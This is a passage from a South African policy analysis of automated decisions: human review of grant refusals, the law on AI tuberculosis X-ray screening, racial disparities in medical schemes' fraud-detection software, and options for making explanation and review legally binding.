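4. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the reviewer.

The clinical experiments considerably support the second premise, and working conditions add to the problem. *Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) reports that Green has also said human overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. The fourth premise, about scapegoats, is easy to see in the case of the clerk who has 72 seconds per file and whose name is on 400 decisions a day. Novazi makes the same point, and uses the term "quasi-automation" for a process in which a person at the end gives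 only the appearance of oversight.

Reviewers who miss 70% of errors are still much better than none, because 3,000 of the 10,000 people wrongly refused get their grants back. Removing the reviewers would leave all 10,000 wrong refusals in place. The trial with traffic lights suggests that agencies can help reviewers miss fewer errors.

This reply holds if the agency would use the software anyway, but not if the promise of review persuaded the minister to approve the system. Suppose that officials working without software would have wrongly refused 5,000 of the same applicants. The software and its reviewers together leave 7,000 wrongly refused, so the public is worse off than before, even though each correction the reviewers make is an improvement. The reply also holds only if the agency keeps looking for faults in the system, and it may stop because it believes the reviewers are dealing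 with them.

Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain approval through a democratic public process before they start. The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) similarly argues that nobody should rely on oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm or adds to it.

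The demand for evidence is the better part of Green's proposal. Public approval is less certain to help, because the SRD grant's rules were published in regulations and their faults still were not fixed. If an agency had planted errors among its refusals and published the results, the public would have had something specific to object to.

### A side effect under section 71

Adding a human reviewer can also reduce people's legal protection. If the reviewer takes a real part in a refusal, section 71 of POPIA no longer applies to it, unless a court treats the software's score as the decision. A bank customer could then lose her right to respond and to receive information about the software's logic, though a grant applicant would keep her rights under PAJA.

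Suppose the 100,000 refusals all involve profiles and would otherwise fall under section 71. If officials genuinely review each one for six minutes, the agency can argue that none is solely automated, including the 7,000 that are still wrong. If officials spend the same total time on only the 20,000 doubtful cases, they correct more errors, but the 80,000 refusals that nobody reviewed remain subject to the prohibition. Section 71 therefore gives the agency a reason to choose the less effective arrangement.

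Novazi argues that a person has a legitimate interest in knowing how an algorithm reached its recommendation even if a human makes the final decision. The 7,000 people affected by mistakes the reviewers missed may need that information most, because the agency can now tell them that an official checked their case.

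## Automated decisions in healthcare

Hospitals, clinics and medical schemes work under health-specific rules as well as POPIA and PAJA. Most of these rules are designed for decisions that a clinician makes and can answer for. They fit poorly where software reads an X-ray and sends a patient home, or flags doctors whose claims look suspicious.

### What patients must know and agree to

The National Health Act 61 of 2003, most of which took effect in May 2005, governs what clinicians tell patients. Under section 6, a health care provider must inform a patient of her health status, the tests and treatments generally available, the benefits, risks, costs and consequences of each, and her right to refuse. Where possible, the provider must use a language she understands and allow for her level of literacy. Section 7 prohibits providing a health service without the patient's informed consent, except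 in cases such as emergencies.

The Act does not mention software. A clinic could argue that the patient consents to an X-ray, and that how the clinic reads it is an internal matter, like the make of the machine. This argument is reasonable if a radiologist also looks at the image, but weaker if the software's score alone sends the patient home, because the software then determines how likely they are to leave with an undetected disease. That is a risk of the procedure, and the clinic need only tell the patient that a computer read the X-ray, that it misses some people who have tuberculosis, and that they should come back if they keep coughing.

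POPIA treats health information as "special personal information". Section 26 prohibits processing it, but section 27 lifts the prohibition on several grounds, including consent. Section 32 adds an exception for health professionals and facilities that need the information to treat a patient or run the practice. A clinic therefore doesn't need separate consent under POPIA to have software score an X-ray for the patient's own care. It would need another justification to let the vendor use the same image to train its next product.

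Section 32 also lets medical schemes and their administrators process health information where necessary to carry out their agreements with members. It allows more detailed rules for schemes, insurers, employers and pension funds. The Information Regulator (2025) has drawn up regulations on health and sex life information, meant to make use of this information more transparent and give people tools to challenge uses that go too far. Section 32 does not provide for more detailed rules for clinics and hospitals, so the patient whose X-ray a computer scored would probably gain little from them.

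### The Health Professions Council's guidance

The Health Professions Council of South Africa (HPCSA) registers doctors, dentists, psychologists, radiographers and several other professions. It published its first ethical guidelines on AI, Booklet 20, in late 2025. Bowmans' *South Africa* (2025), a law firm's summary dated 24 November, notes that the council expects all registered medical practitioners to know them. On 4 December, HPCSA's *Updated Ethical Guidelines* (2025) confirmed the publication and said the guidelines aim to protect confidentiality, uphold professional judgement and support equitable care.

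Moonstone's *New HPCSA rules put patients’ voices first in life-and-death decisions* reports that Booklet 20 allows AI to support a practitioner but leaves the final decision to the practitioner. Although the booklet is not legislation, the council can discipline practitioners for unprofessional conduct, and it uses its ethical guidelines as a standard for judging their conduct.

The guideline on who makes the final decision works well for a doctor who asks a program for a second opinion. It is harder to apply to mass screening, where software is used so that practitioners don't have to look at most of the images. It also doesn't directly bind nurses, who register with the South African Nursing Council, even if a nurse at a clinic uses the software's score to make the final decision about who gets a laboratory test.

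Under section 4.1 of the booklet, practitioners should use only technology that is neither secret nor claimed to be secret. Taken literally, this would rule out most commercial X-ray software, since vendors treat their models' weights as trade secrets. The council more likely wants practitioners to avoid products whose purpose and performance are undocumented, but it would help if the booklet stated this.

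### SAHPRA's requirements for AI devices

The South African Health Products Regulatory Authority (SAHPRA) regulates medicines and medical devices. The Medicines and Related Substances Act 101 of 1965 defines medical devices to include software that its manufacturer intends for diagnosing or monitoring disease, so a program that scores X-rays for tuberculosis is a device even if it runs on an ordinary laptop. SAHPRA's *Regulatory Requirements of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Medical Devices* (26 September 2025) sets out what the regulator expects from companies that make or import such products.

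An importer or manufacturer needs an establishment licence under section 22C of the Act and must list its devices. SAHPRA sorts devices into four risk classes, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Software that directly drives or influences clinical decisions will probably fall into class C or D if a mistake could seriously harm a patient. Tuberculosis screening software largely fits this description. For classes C and D, the company must show prior approval in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Europe, Japan or the United States, or prequalification by the World Health Organization (WHO).

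SAHPRA does not yet register individual devices. Spotlight's *Medical devices aren’t regulated in SA, but that is set to change* (2025) traces SAHPRA's legal mandate to a 2015 amendment that came into force in 2017, so this gap has lasted for years. SAHPRA writes that every AI device "shall require authorisation" before use, but for now the main legal requirement is that the company hold a licence. A clinic manager can't look up in a public register whether SAHPRA has approved a particular version of a program.

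Foreign approval also doesn't establish that software works on South African patients' lungs. SAHPRA asks whether a device trained on foreign data performs equally well on local populations. Companies have to justify gaps in their data and disclose known limitations. SAHPRA also wants them to compare performance across groups, such as by sex, age and ethnicity, but only "where applicable".

SAHPRA wants clinicians to receive an understandable rationale for a recommendation. If the model is too complex for that, as neural networks often are, SAHPRA accepts clear information about error rates together with training for users. This is more practical than the withdrawn AI policy's general demand for understandable outputs, because it specifies what a company must provide when it cannot give a rationale. The document gives less weight to human oversight, which it lists as one example of a safeguard,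 alongside "fallback mechanisms". It does not require a person to review each result.

Companies must keep monitoring a device after they sell it. SAHPRA suggests checking whether samples of its results are correct and recording when clinicians reject its suggestions. SAHPRA has no final rules on software updates yet, and is waiting for international guidance on plans that would let a company make agreed changes without a new application. An update to X-ray software can change its scores, and a clinic that keeps its old cut-off may then start missing more patients.

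### Who answers for a wrong output

If software scores an X-ray as normal, a doctor accepts the score, and the patient turns out to have tuberculosis, the doctor remains responsible for the decision under Booklet 20. That doesn't by itself make her negligent, because a South African court would ask whether a reasonably competent practitioner in her position would have acted as she did. She has a good defence if she used a validated program for its stated purpose and nothing else suggested disease, but a poor one if, for example, the patient was coughing blood.

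If a doctor rejects a wrong score and orders a test, the patient is better off and the doctor has done nothing wrong. She or her clinic should still report the error, because SAHPRA wants companies to encourage reports of erratic software behaviour even when nobody has been harmed. If she rejects a score that was right, the same negligence test applies, but the patient's lawyer can now point to a warning in the file. Doctors may therefore find it safer to follow the software whenever they are unsure, which would add to the automation bias that experiments have found.

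If the clinic is public, the patient would normally sue the provincial health department, which is liable for its employees' negligence. He could also argue that the department itself was negligent, for example by choosing a cut-off without testing it locally. This argument fits better if no clinician looked at the image.

Claims against the company are less certain. The Consumer Protection Act 68 of 2008 counts software as goods and makes producers and importers liable for harm from defective goods without proof of negligence. In a 2016 case about a cyclist injured by a power line, the Supreme Court of Appeal limited such claims to consumers. A court would have to decide whether a patient is a consumer of software that a free clinic bought and used on their X-ray. SAHPRA separately requires reports of adverse events and gives as an example a misdiagnosis by software that delays treatment,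 but someone has to discover the error before it can be reported.

### How software screens for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis screening software uses a neural network to score a digital chest X-ray, and usually adds a coloured map of the areas that raised the score. People who score at or above the health service's cut-off give a sputum sample for a laboratory test. The health service uses the X-ray only to decide whom to test, because scars from an old infection or another lung disease can look much like tuberculosis.

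The chance that a person with a given score has tuberculosis depends on how common the disease is among the people screened, so a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance. Scores from different products, or from two versions of one product, are not interchangeable.

Since 2021, WHO has recommended that software may replace human readers of digital X-rays when health services screen people aged 15 and over for tuberculosis. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as low. WHO also advises programmes to set the software's cut-off for their own population. Health services need other arrangements for screening children under 15.

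In a 2021 study published in npj Digital Medicine, Jana Fehr and colleagues tested one such program, CAD4TB, in rural KwaZulu-Natal. A mobile health team screened 9,914 people. Those with symptoms or a score above a deliberately low cut-off of 25 had their sputum tested, and the laboratory confirmed tuberculosis in 99 of them. The team would have missed 78 of these people if it had only asked about coughs and fevers, because they had no symptoms.

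The researchers also had a radiologist read the images without knowing the results. The version of the program used in the field found as many of the confirmed cases as the radiologist but raised more false alarms. A newer version roughly matched the radiologist on both measures. The radiologist judged the X-rays of 19 of the 99 confirmed cases to be normal, so human review is not a complete safeguard either.

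The researchers didn't test sputum from people with neither symptoms nor a raised score, so they couldn't count the cases that both checks missed. The program's true sensitivity, the share of sick people it finds, may be lower than the 99 confirmed cases suggest.

It is less clear whether the software works equally well for everyone. Fehr and colleagues found that HIV status made no difference to its performance. Zhi Zhen Qin and colleagues later compared commercial products using X-rays of 774 participants in South Africa's national tuberculosis survey (The Lancet Digital Health, 2024). The products generally performed worst in older people, people with HIV and people who had had tuberculosis before. The second study is better evidence about such software in general, because it covered many products and the whole country. Very large numbers of people in South Africa have HIV or have already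 had tuberculosis, so software could have good average accuracy but perform poorly for those most at risk.

### Screening 1,000 people

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 2% of whom have tuberculosis. The software flags 90% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 70% of those without it (its specificity). In 2014, WHO set these levels of sensitivity and specificity as the minimum for a test used to decide who needs further testing.

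| | Has tuberculosis | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above the cut-off | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Below the cut-off | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 312 people above the cut-off, or about 6%, have the disease. Nobody starts treatment on the score alone, and the laboratory test corrects most of the false positives. The 294 healthy people give a sputum sample, worry for a few days and in most cases learn that they are well. This is still a burden, particularly if the laboratory is already overloaded.

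Of the 688 people who score below the cut-off and go home, two have tuberculosis, and nothing in the process will detect it. No clinician need have looked at their images, the laboratory never receives their samples, and they have no reason to complain about a good result. They may find out months later, when they are sicker and have perhaps infected their families. Even then, they are unlikely to connect their illness with a score they may never have heard about.

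Negative results get the least human supervision, and patients are also least likely to contest them. Unlike a refused grant applicant, who knows that she didn't get the money, a patient with a false negative is unlikely to know that the result is wrong, so even a good appeal process is nearly useless. Section 71 of POPIA may well apply to a result that no person considered, since it covers health profiles, but the patient would still have to know that he had something to challenge.

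Explaining the score doesn't help much either. The coloured map can show a doctor which part of the lung to look at, but for a patient below the cut-off it may show nothing. The error rate is more useful to him. If the clinic tells him that the software misses about one in ten people with tuberculosis, he at least knows that a normal result doesn't rule it out.

The clinic could also change what happens to people below the cut-off:

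- **Have a person read all 688 images.** At two minutes each, this takes about 23 hours. The two missed cases probably look close to normal, so the reader may miss them too.
- **Lower the cut-off.** Suppose this raises sensitivity to 95% but cuts specificity to 50%. The software finds one more case, and 196 more healthy people need a laboratory test.
- **Test anyone with symptoms, whatever the score.** This costs little and doesn't depend on the image. It misses people who feel well, who were the large majority of confirmed cases in KwaZulu-Natal.
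- **Test high-risk people whatever the score.** This would cover people with HIV or previous tuberculosis, for whom the software may work worst.

Clinics should at least give people with symptoms a laboratory test, whatever their X-ray score. The man whose X-ray scored just below the cut-off would have had one under the procedure in KwaZulu-Natal because he had a cough. His clinic was wrong to follow the score when the nurse could hear him coughing.

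The health service also has to test the sputum of some people whom the software has cleared, because none of these measures shows how many sick people it is missing. A single clinic can't do this usefully, because only one in 344 of the people cleared has the disease. If a province screened 100,000 people with the same software, about 68,800 would fall below the cut-off and 200 of those would be sick. Testing a random 5% of them, or 3,440 people, would find about ten cases if the laboratory test were perfect. If the province found 30, it would know that the cut-off was too high or the software was failing.

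### Places without a radiologist

Requiring a person to read every X-ray would be safer if trained readers were available everywhere. Writing in *AI* for the Medical Protection Society, a doctors' indemnity organisation, Hitzeroth (2026) describes a public health system with too few staff, limited money and a high burden of disease. In many districts a mobile clinic can take an X-ray, but nobody nearby has the training to interpret it.

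Suppose a province wants to screen 10,000 people, 200 of whom have tuberculosis, but has enough trained readers for only 2,000. Software alone would find 180 cases and miss 20. If the province required a trained reader for every screening, and the readers made no mistakes, it would find 40 cases and miss 160 because those people would not be screened. Requiring a reader would therefore leave eight times as many sick people undetected as using software alone.

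If a province already employs people to read screening images and wants to save money by dismissing them, it should have to show that the software does at least as well, because it would be replacing a working service. A health department might also get the software by arguing that it is better than no screening, then never hire the radiologists who would handle complicated cases. That risk is a good reason to watch the department's staffing plans, but not to withhold screening from people who currently get none.

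A duty of human oversight should therefore not require a person to look at every image. In screening, oversight finds the most errors when a person chooses the cut-off using local data, tests a sample of the people the software clears, and can withdraw a version that misses too many cases. Booklet 20 concentrates on the practitioner's judgement about an individual patient, so it gives little guidance on this kind of oversight. SAHPRA's monitoring rules are more relevant, but they assign monitoring mainly to the manufacturer, which does not have the patients or the laboratory needed for these tests.

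### How medical schemes look for fraud

Medical schemes use software to look for "fraud, waste and abuse" by doctors, physiotherapists and other practitioners. The industry uses this phrase widely, but the Medical Schemes Act 131 of 1998 does not define it. The software supports schemes' power under section 59(3) of the Act to recover money lost through fraud, theft, negligence or misconduct by deducting it from future payments to the provider. Because the software doesn't diagnose or treat anyone, it isn't a medical device and SAHPRA's rules don't apply to it.

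In early 2019, black practitioners and associations representing them alleged that schemes were targeting them because of their race. They complained of audits, withheld payments and pressure to sign acknowledgements of debt. The Council for Medical Schemes, which regulates the industry, appointed a panel of three advocates to investigate. It examined three organisations:

- Discovery Health, an administrator, had built its own Risk Rating Tool.
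- The Government Employees Medical Scheme (GEMS) outsourced detection to a company that used a tool bought from IBM.
- Medscheme, another administrator, licensed a system from the American company Fair Isaac.

Medscheme and Discovery Health cover much of the medical scheme industry. They administer 16 and 18 schemes respectively, according to Moonstone's *BHF and Discovery challenge section 59 report’s conclusions*.

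In all three systems, software or a tip-off flagged a practitioner, and staff then asked for records and decided whether there had been wrongdoing. All three therefore had a "human in the loop", as the withdrawn AI policy uses the term.

The advocates Ngcukaitobi, Hassim and Williams published the *Interim Report of the Section 59 Investigation Panel* in January 2021, after GEMS failed to get a court order to stop them. Their preliminary finding was that all three systems had unfairly discriminated against black practitioners between 2012 and 2019. The investigation then stalled for two years. Their *Final Report of the Section 59 Investigation Panel* is dated 25 April 2025, and they handed it to the health minister that July.

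### The statistics behind the finding

The panel's statistician, Zaid Kimmie, obtained the names of practitioners whom the three organisations had found guilty of fraud, waste or abuse from 2012 to June 2019. The data didn't record race, so he inferred it from surnames. His "black" category included Indian and coloured practitioners, and he classified anyone he couldn't place as not black. Misclassifying black practitioners this way would make the disparity look smaller, provided the errors were unrelated to guilt.

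He then calculated a risk ratio, which is the share of black practitioners found guilty divided by the share of other practitioners found guilty. If a scheme found 3% of black practitioners and 2% of others guilty, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio of 1 means that both groups were found guilty at the same rate.

The overall ratio in the interim results was almost 1.5, but it varied widely between professions. For physiotherapists, it was 12 at Medscheme, 6 at GEMS and 1.87 at Discovery.

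The organisations made two technical criticisms that Kimmie accepted. He had counted hospitals and companies as practitioners who were not black, and he had ignored how often each practice dealt with the scheme. GEMS illustrated the second problem with ten hypothetical doctors. If five black doctors each have 95 consultations with its members and five others each have 5, the black doctors account for 95% of consultations, so GEMS will naturally find more irregular claims among them.

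Kimmie reran the analysis in 2023. He removed just under 6,500 practices that were obviously corporate and adjusted for the number of visits or claims. The results barely changed the overall picture:

| Organisation | Interim results for selected years | Final results, 2012 to June 2019 | The organisation's own figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMS | 1.5 (2013) to 2.5 (2017) | 1.5 to 2.39 | 1.28 |
| Medscheme | About 4 (2016 and 2017) | 3.21 to 3.41 | 0.88 to 2.99 |
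| Discovery | 1.25 (2014) to 1.61 (2017) | 1.37 to 2.34 | 1.09 |

The ranges in the final results come from different ways of treating corporate practices and visits. Medscheme's range is the highest and the most stable. Results for single years are much less certain. Medscheme's ratio for 2015 was about 8, but there were so few cases that the true figure could plausibly have been from about 5 to 15.

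The same caution applies to results for one profession in one year. Ngcukaitobi and colleagues highlight a ratio of more than 6 for Medscheme's anaesthetists in 2018 and about 3.5 for Discovery's psychiatrists in 2017. With dozens of professions and several years to choose from, some ratios will be high by chance. Ngcukaitobi and colleagues also sometimes overstate their results, for example by saying that a ratio of four means "400% more likely" when it means 300% more likely.

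The panel made a more serious mistake about statistical significance. It reasoned that if a result was very unlikely to be chance, it could probably be attributed to the practitioner being black. But a significance test can rule out only chance as the explanation, not some other difference between the groups.

### The schemes' objections

Discovery argued that differences in how practitioners are paid explain most of the gap. Some receive payment directly from the scheme, while others charge the patient, who claims the money back. Discovery said direct payment creates more opportunity for fraud. In its own data for 2019, 81% of black practitioners were on direct payment, compared with 65% of others.

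Kimmie rejected this because he didn't consider direct payment a confounder, which is a factor that affects the finding of guilt and is linked to race without resulting from it. Black practitioners are more likely to treat patients who can't pay upfront, so he saw direct payment as one of the ways race leads to a different outcome. Adjusting for it would hide part of the disparity he was trying to measure.

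He is right if the question is the size of the total disparity. But someone trying to fix the disparity needs to know whether direct payment helps explain it, so Discovery's question was still worth answering. Its figures suggest that direct payment can't explain all of it. Even if every practitioner found guilty had been on direct payment, and race made no further difference, the ratio would be 81 divided by 65, or about 1.25, which is below Kimmie's lowest overall estimate for Discovery of 1.37. Discovery reached 1.09 by adjusting for other factors too, including tip-offs.

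Medscheme and GEMS argued that they had to investigate tip-offs and weren't responsible for who was reported. The panel replied that this could not explain why investigations of those practitioners ended in more findings of guilt. The organisations' own figures also weaken the argument. Medscheme's ratio was still 2.99 when it counted only the cases its software had flagged. GEMS calculated 1.24 for cases from its software and 1.3 for those from its hotline, which suggests that the tip-offs were about as uneven as the software's flags.

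GEMS also suggested that economic hardship might lead to more irregular claims. The panel thought it illogical to explain away racial disparities by pointing to disadvantage that results from race. That is a strong objection to treating hardship as an excuse, but it doesn't show that hardship has no effect on billing.

The panel's interpretation depends most on the assumption that black and other practitioners are equally likely to submit irregular claims. Ngcukaitobi and colleagues call this assumption fair but offer no direct evidence for it. They also did not try to check whether individual findings of guilt were right. The data therefore establish that outcomes differed by race and strongly suggest a need for investigation, but they can't show how much of the difference came from unfair treatment.

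The panel partly recognised this in its final conclusions. It made a factual finding that the ratios showed racial discrimination, but retreated from the interim report's legal finding that the discrimination was unfair. Its reasons were the passage of time, changes at the schemes and the risk of long litigation. Cape Argus (2025) reported Ngcukaitobi as saying that the ratios were "not scientific certainties" but "highly probable indicators of discrimination".

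Discovery rejected the conclusions as resting on "unscientific assumptions", according to Business Day's *Discovery hits back at Section 59 report, calling findings flawed and unscientific* (2025). This criticism is fair for the assumption of equal behaviour, but not for the risk ratios, which are based on the organisations' own records and changed little after Kimmie addressed their technical criticisms.

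### What explanation and review would have revealed

If a doctor's long consultations put her practice on a list, a useful notice would give her the figures, name the claims in question and describe the comparison group. She could then reply that most of her patients are old. GEMS told the panel that its letters now set out the irregular pattern and exactly what information it needs, and that its old templates may have given the impression that it had already decided.

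Such a notice can expose a mistake about one doctor, but it wouldn't have shown her that the system found black practitioners guilty more often. An investigator who reviews files one at a time wouldn't notice a ratio of 1.5 either. To detect it, someone has to add up the outcomes by group, and the schemes apparently didn't do this routinely before practitioners complained.

Kimmie could do it only for the final outcome, because the panel had records of who was found guilty and not of who was flagged. The same ratio can come from quite different faults. Suppose two schemes each deal with 1,000 black practitioners and 1,000 others:

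| Scheme and group | Flagged by software | Found guilty by staff | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A, black practitioners | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Scheme A, others | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Scheme B, black practitioners | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Scheme B, others | 60 | 15 | 25% |

Schemes A and B both have a risk ratio of 2. At scheme A, the disparity comes from the software, and the investigators don't correct it. At scheme B, the software flags both groups equally, and the disparity comes from the investigators. A better algorithm would therefore not reduce the disparity at scheme B, and inspecting the existing one would misleadingly suggest that the scheme treats both groups equally.

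Discovery complained that Kimmie had ignored the rate at which its software flagged practitioners. The panel answered that it had never asked him to examine that rate. This is an adequate defence of his ratios, but the missing flagging rates would have been the most useful figures for deciding what to change.

Even they wouldn't settle whether scheme A's flags were justified. Its investigators may have upheld 30% in each group because the flags were equally sound, or because they tended to accept whatever the software sent them. The scheme could find out by giving new reviewers a random sample of closed files with the names, flags and original decisions removed. If the new reviewers clear many more black practitioners than the first investigators did, the original reviews were at fault.

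From April 2022, Medscheme replaced the licensed software with its own system, DOTS, which uses machine learning to predict irregular claims. Medscheme told the panel that DOTS uses no information that identifies race, and that staff see a practitioner's details only after a case is flagged. Managers must approve the main steps of an investigation.

Hiding names until the software has flagged someone may reduce prejudice at the start. But a billing pattern can be a proxy for race, and if Medscheme trained DOTS on past findings of guilt, the model may have learned the racial disparity in those findings. Medscheme didn't tell the panel what the inputs were, though it offered to discuss how the system works.

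The panel recommended "complete transparency" about the software. Discovery had objected that publishing its methods would show dishonest practitioners how to avoid detection. That concern is reasonable for exact thresholds, and the panel accepted full disclosure to the Council for Medical Schemes alone as a fallback. This would be enough to audit the system as a whole, but a practitioner about to lose money still needs to know which claims the scheme disputes and why. Telling her this reveals little that a fraudster could use.

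### Fair procedure for practitioners

The panel's conclusions on procedure have had more practical effect than its statistics. It decided that schemes exercise a public power when they recover money under section 59(3), so the constitutional right to fair administrative action applies. It thought the common law would require similar fairness even if the power were private. This would largely resolve the doubt about whether the doctor can rely on administrative law against a private scheme, but the panel's view doesn't bind the courts.

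On this view, a scheme must give a practitioner notice and a chance to respond before it deducts money or stops paying her directly. Stopping direct payment can be very damaging, because she then has to collect from patients who may have spent the money or never had it. The panel also thought that schemes should not threaten to stop direct payment to obtain confidential patient files.

The schemes say they have changed their procedures. GEMS says it used to assess tip-offs within 48 hours and now takes ten working days, and that its analysts' performance targets discourage them from suspending direct payment for more than 30 days. Discovery says it set up a committee to distinguish fraud from honest billing mistakes, and ran 17 workshops on billing codes in 2022 and 2023. Solutionist Thinkers, an association of practitioners, agreed in 2023 that GEMS had improved but said Medscheme's auditors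 had become "brutal and ruthless".

The final recommendations include warning practitioners as soon as a problem appears, reviewing the practice of auditing three years of claims, and helping practitioners negotiate with schemes. Early warnings may do the most good, because a doctor who learns promptly that she is using the wrong code can correct it before three years of honest mistakes become a debt that could close her practice. The schemes replied that they need long periods of data to detect some patterns. That is a good reason to audit old claims when they suspect fraud, but not to delay a warning about an obvious coding error.

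The panel also wants schemes to calculate risk ratios for each profession every year, using an improved version of Kimmie's method. This requires information on race, which POPIA treats as special personal information. The Act should not prevent this, because section 29 allows information on race to be processed to comply with laws and measures that protect people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination. A scheme that removes race from its fraud software still has to keep or estimate it elsewhere to check whether the software treats people equally.

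The council does not have to accept any of these recommendations. Parliament's health committee announced on 11 July 2025 that it would consult legal advisers on amendments to make schemes more transparent and accountable (Parliament of South Africa, 2025).

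## How a binding duty could be written and enforced

A binding duty to explain automated decisions and have people check them needs to specify which decisions it covers. Public bodies use software for thousands of small tasks, and minor ones, such as choosing the order in which a clinic's labels are printed, don't require a hearing.

### Defining "high-impact"

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies gave examples of high-risk AI in the withdrawn draft policy but did not define it. It called credit scoring, law enforcement and health care high-risk contexts. Elsewhere it added systems that control water, energy grids and emergency responses, and "consumer decision-making systems". It did not list social grants. The department's timetable refers to unacceptable, high, medium and low risks but leaves the criteria for each class until later, so a hospital could not have used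 the draft to classify its software.

Lawmakers could decide which systems the duty covers by listing sectors, by asking how a decision affects the person, or by scoring each system. Two hypothetical systems show how much the choice matters. In the first, a chatbot on SASSA's website wrongly tells Nomsa, who earns R400 a month, that people with any income can't get the SRD grant, so she doesn't apply. In the second, a provincial hospital uses software to rank 600 patients waiting for heart surgery, and a man drops from 40th place to 400th.

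A list of sectors is the easiest definition to apply. If it includes health care, it covers a hospital's waiting list, but also the software that reorders its bathroom supplies. Adding social security would cover SASSA's chatbot, but not a phone company's assistant that gives Nomsa the same wrong answer.

Listing uses instead of sectors excludes the toilet paper but creates new gaps. The EU's AI Act lists systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for benefits and health care, and systems that triage emergency patients. A waiting list for planned surgery arguably fits neither description, though the software might still be high-risk as a medical device. The chatbot probably wouldn't be covered either, because it only gives advice about eligibility.

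Whether section 71 of POPIA applies depends partly on how a decision affects the person. This works fairly well for the waiting list, since a man who drops 360 places may die before his operation. But most patients move only a few places, and the hospital has to know whether the duty applies before it runs the software. The duty should therefore depend on the worst effect the system could plausibly have on any patient. The chatbot is harder to cover, because section 71 also requires a decision. Nobody decided anything about Nomsa, although she lost R370 a month, just as she would have if SASSA had refused her. An effects test would cover her only if it also applied to official advice that people rely on when deciding whether to claim.

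A scored assessment adds up several kinds of risk. Suppose a system counts as high-impact if it gets at least 8 of 12 points:

| Question (0 to 3 points each) | Grant chatbot | Waiting-list software |
|---|---|---|
| How serious can a mistake be? | 2 | 3 |
| How hard is it to put right? | 2 | 3 |
| How many people does the system affect? | 3 | 1 |
| How likely is it that nobody will catch the mistake? | 3 | 0 |
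| Total | 10 | 7 |

The chatbot counts as high-impact and the waiting list doesn't, even though only a mistake in the waiting list could lead to someone's death. Because the points are added together, a small number of patients can offset the seriousness of a mistake. The hospital also gave itself 0 on the last question because it assumed that a surgeon would notice errors, which the experiments on automation bias give good reason to doubt. SASSA could similarly reduce its total to 6 by answering 0 to the first two questions on the ground that the chatbot "only provides information".

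The best definition would name a few uses that always count, such as refusing a grant or ranking patients for treatment, and add an effects test for uses that lawmakers didn't foresee. It should also refer to software rather than AI, because a narrow definition of AI could exclude SASSA's bank check. Scores are more useful for deciding what kind of oversight a system needs. For example, having an official read every chatbot answer would be pointless, but SASSA could test the chatbot on 500 common questions each month and backdate applications from people the chatbot had misinformed.

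### Legal routes to a binding duty

Several institutions could create such a duty, and some of them already have the power they need.

| Route | Who could act | What it could change | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending section 71 of POPIA | Parliament | Remove the profile requirement and extend the contract safeguards to decisions under a law | Decisions in which an official takes a real part, and advice |
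| Code of conduct under POPIA | Information Regulator | Set safeguards for bodies that pay grants | Faulty eligibility and appeal rules in regulations |
| Regulations under the Social Assistance Act | Minister of Social Development | Set the content of refusal notices, the evidence allowed on appeal and deadlines | Student aid, unemployment insurance and health care |
| Regulations under the National Health Act | Minister of Health | Require clinics to test cut-offs and negative results locally | Medical schemes' fraud software, which comes under another Act |
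| Directive to the public service | Minister for Public Service and Administration | Set procedures for national and provincial departments | Private bodies, municipalities and probably SASSA |
| Dedicated AI Act | Parliament | Create new rights, penalties and institutions | Fixed rules, if it covers only software that learns |

An amendment to section 71 could be short, but simply deleting the words about profiles would go too far. The section would then prohibit a municipality from sending automatic water bills, which also have legal consequences, unless an exception applied. Parliament could avoid this by limiting the wider rule to decisions that refuse, reduce or stop something a person needs. *The regulator is watching* (2026), a summary by the law firm Werksmans of a briefing on 31 August, reports that the Information Regulator intends to propose amendments to POPIA on fines. Parliament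 could amend section 71 in the same bill.

The Information Regulator could issue a code of conduct without waiting for a bill. In its *2025/2026 Annual Performance Plan* (2025), chairperson Pansy Tlakula announced a code on gated accesses, such as housing estates whose guards collect visitors' details. The Regulator chose this subject itself after a public outcry about excessive data collection. It could use the same power for grant decisions, which affect many more people. Under section 68 of POPIA, breaking a code counts as breaching the conditions for lawful processing, so the Regulator could enforce it. But a code could not make the SRD tribunal accept new evidence while the grant regulations forbid it.

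The Regulator can also make regulations on some subjects, and has published final ones on health information, according to Lifestyle and Tech's *South Africa data protection recent developments and enforcement trends* (2026). POPIA gives it no equally specific power to regulate automated decisions, so a code is the safer choice.

For grants, the quickest way to create a binding duty is through the minister's regulations. Ministers have amended the SRD regulations several times, and a new version could change both the notices and the appeal. It would also count as a law under section 71(2)(b), so adequate safeguards in it could make SASSA's automated decisions lawful under POPIA. But the minister is defending the present checks in court, so she may add safeguards only if the Supreme Court of Appeal requires them.

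In health, the minister could add requirements to the existing norms and standards for hospitals and clinics. The Office of Health Standards Compliance already inspects facilities against those norms and standards, so the change would not need a new inspectorate. Inspectors would need some training to check, for example, whether a clinic has tested its X-ray cut-off, which is quite different from checking for basic supplies such as soap.

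A directive to the public service would reach provincial hospitals, because their staff work for provincial departments. It probably wouldn't bind SASSA, which makes by far the most automated decisions discussed here, because SASSA is a separate public entity. A refused applicant also couldn't enforce the directive directly, though she could cite a department's failure to follow it in a PAJA review.

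A dedicated AI Act could cover both private and public bodies and close most of these gaps. The department suggested that legislation might regulate applications, models and infrastructure, and that legal protections should start with applications, where people feel the effects. This is sensible because Nomsa needs a remedy against SASSA's decision whatever model or data centre is behind it. But an Act would probably take the longest. MPs were still considering the idea in November 2026, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026), and the department is still redrafting the policy that an Act might build on.

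Government should therefore start with the grant regulations and a code, then amend section 71. An AI Act would still be useful for systems that no existing regulator supervises, but refused applicants shouldn't have to wait for it.

### The draft's proposed machinery

The department proposed both new duties and new institutions. Many of them overlap with what South Africa already has.

| Proposal | Existing equivalent | What it would add |
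|---|---|---|
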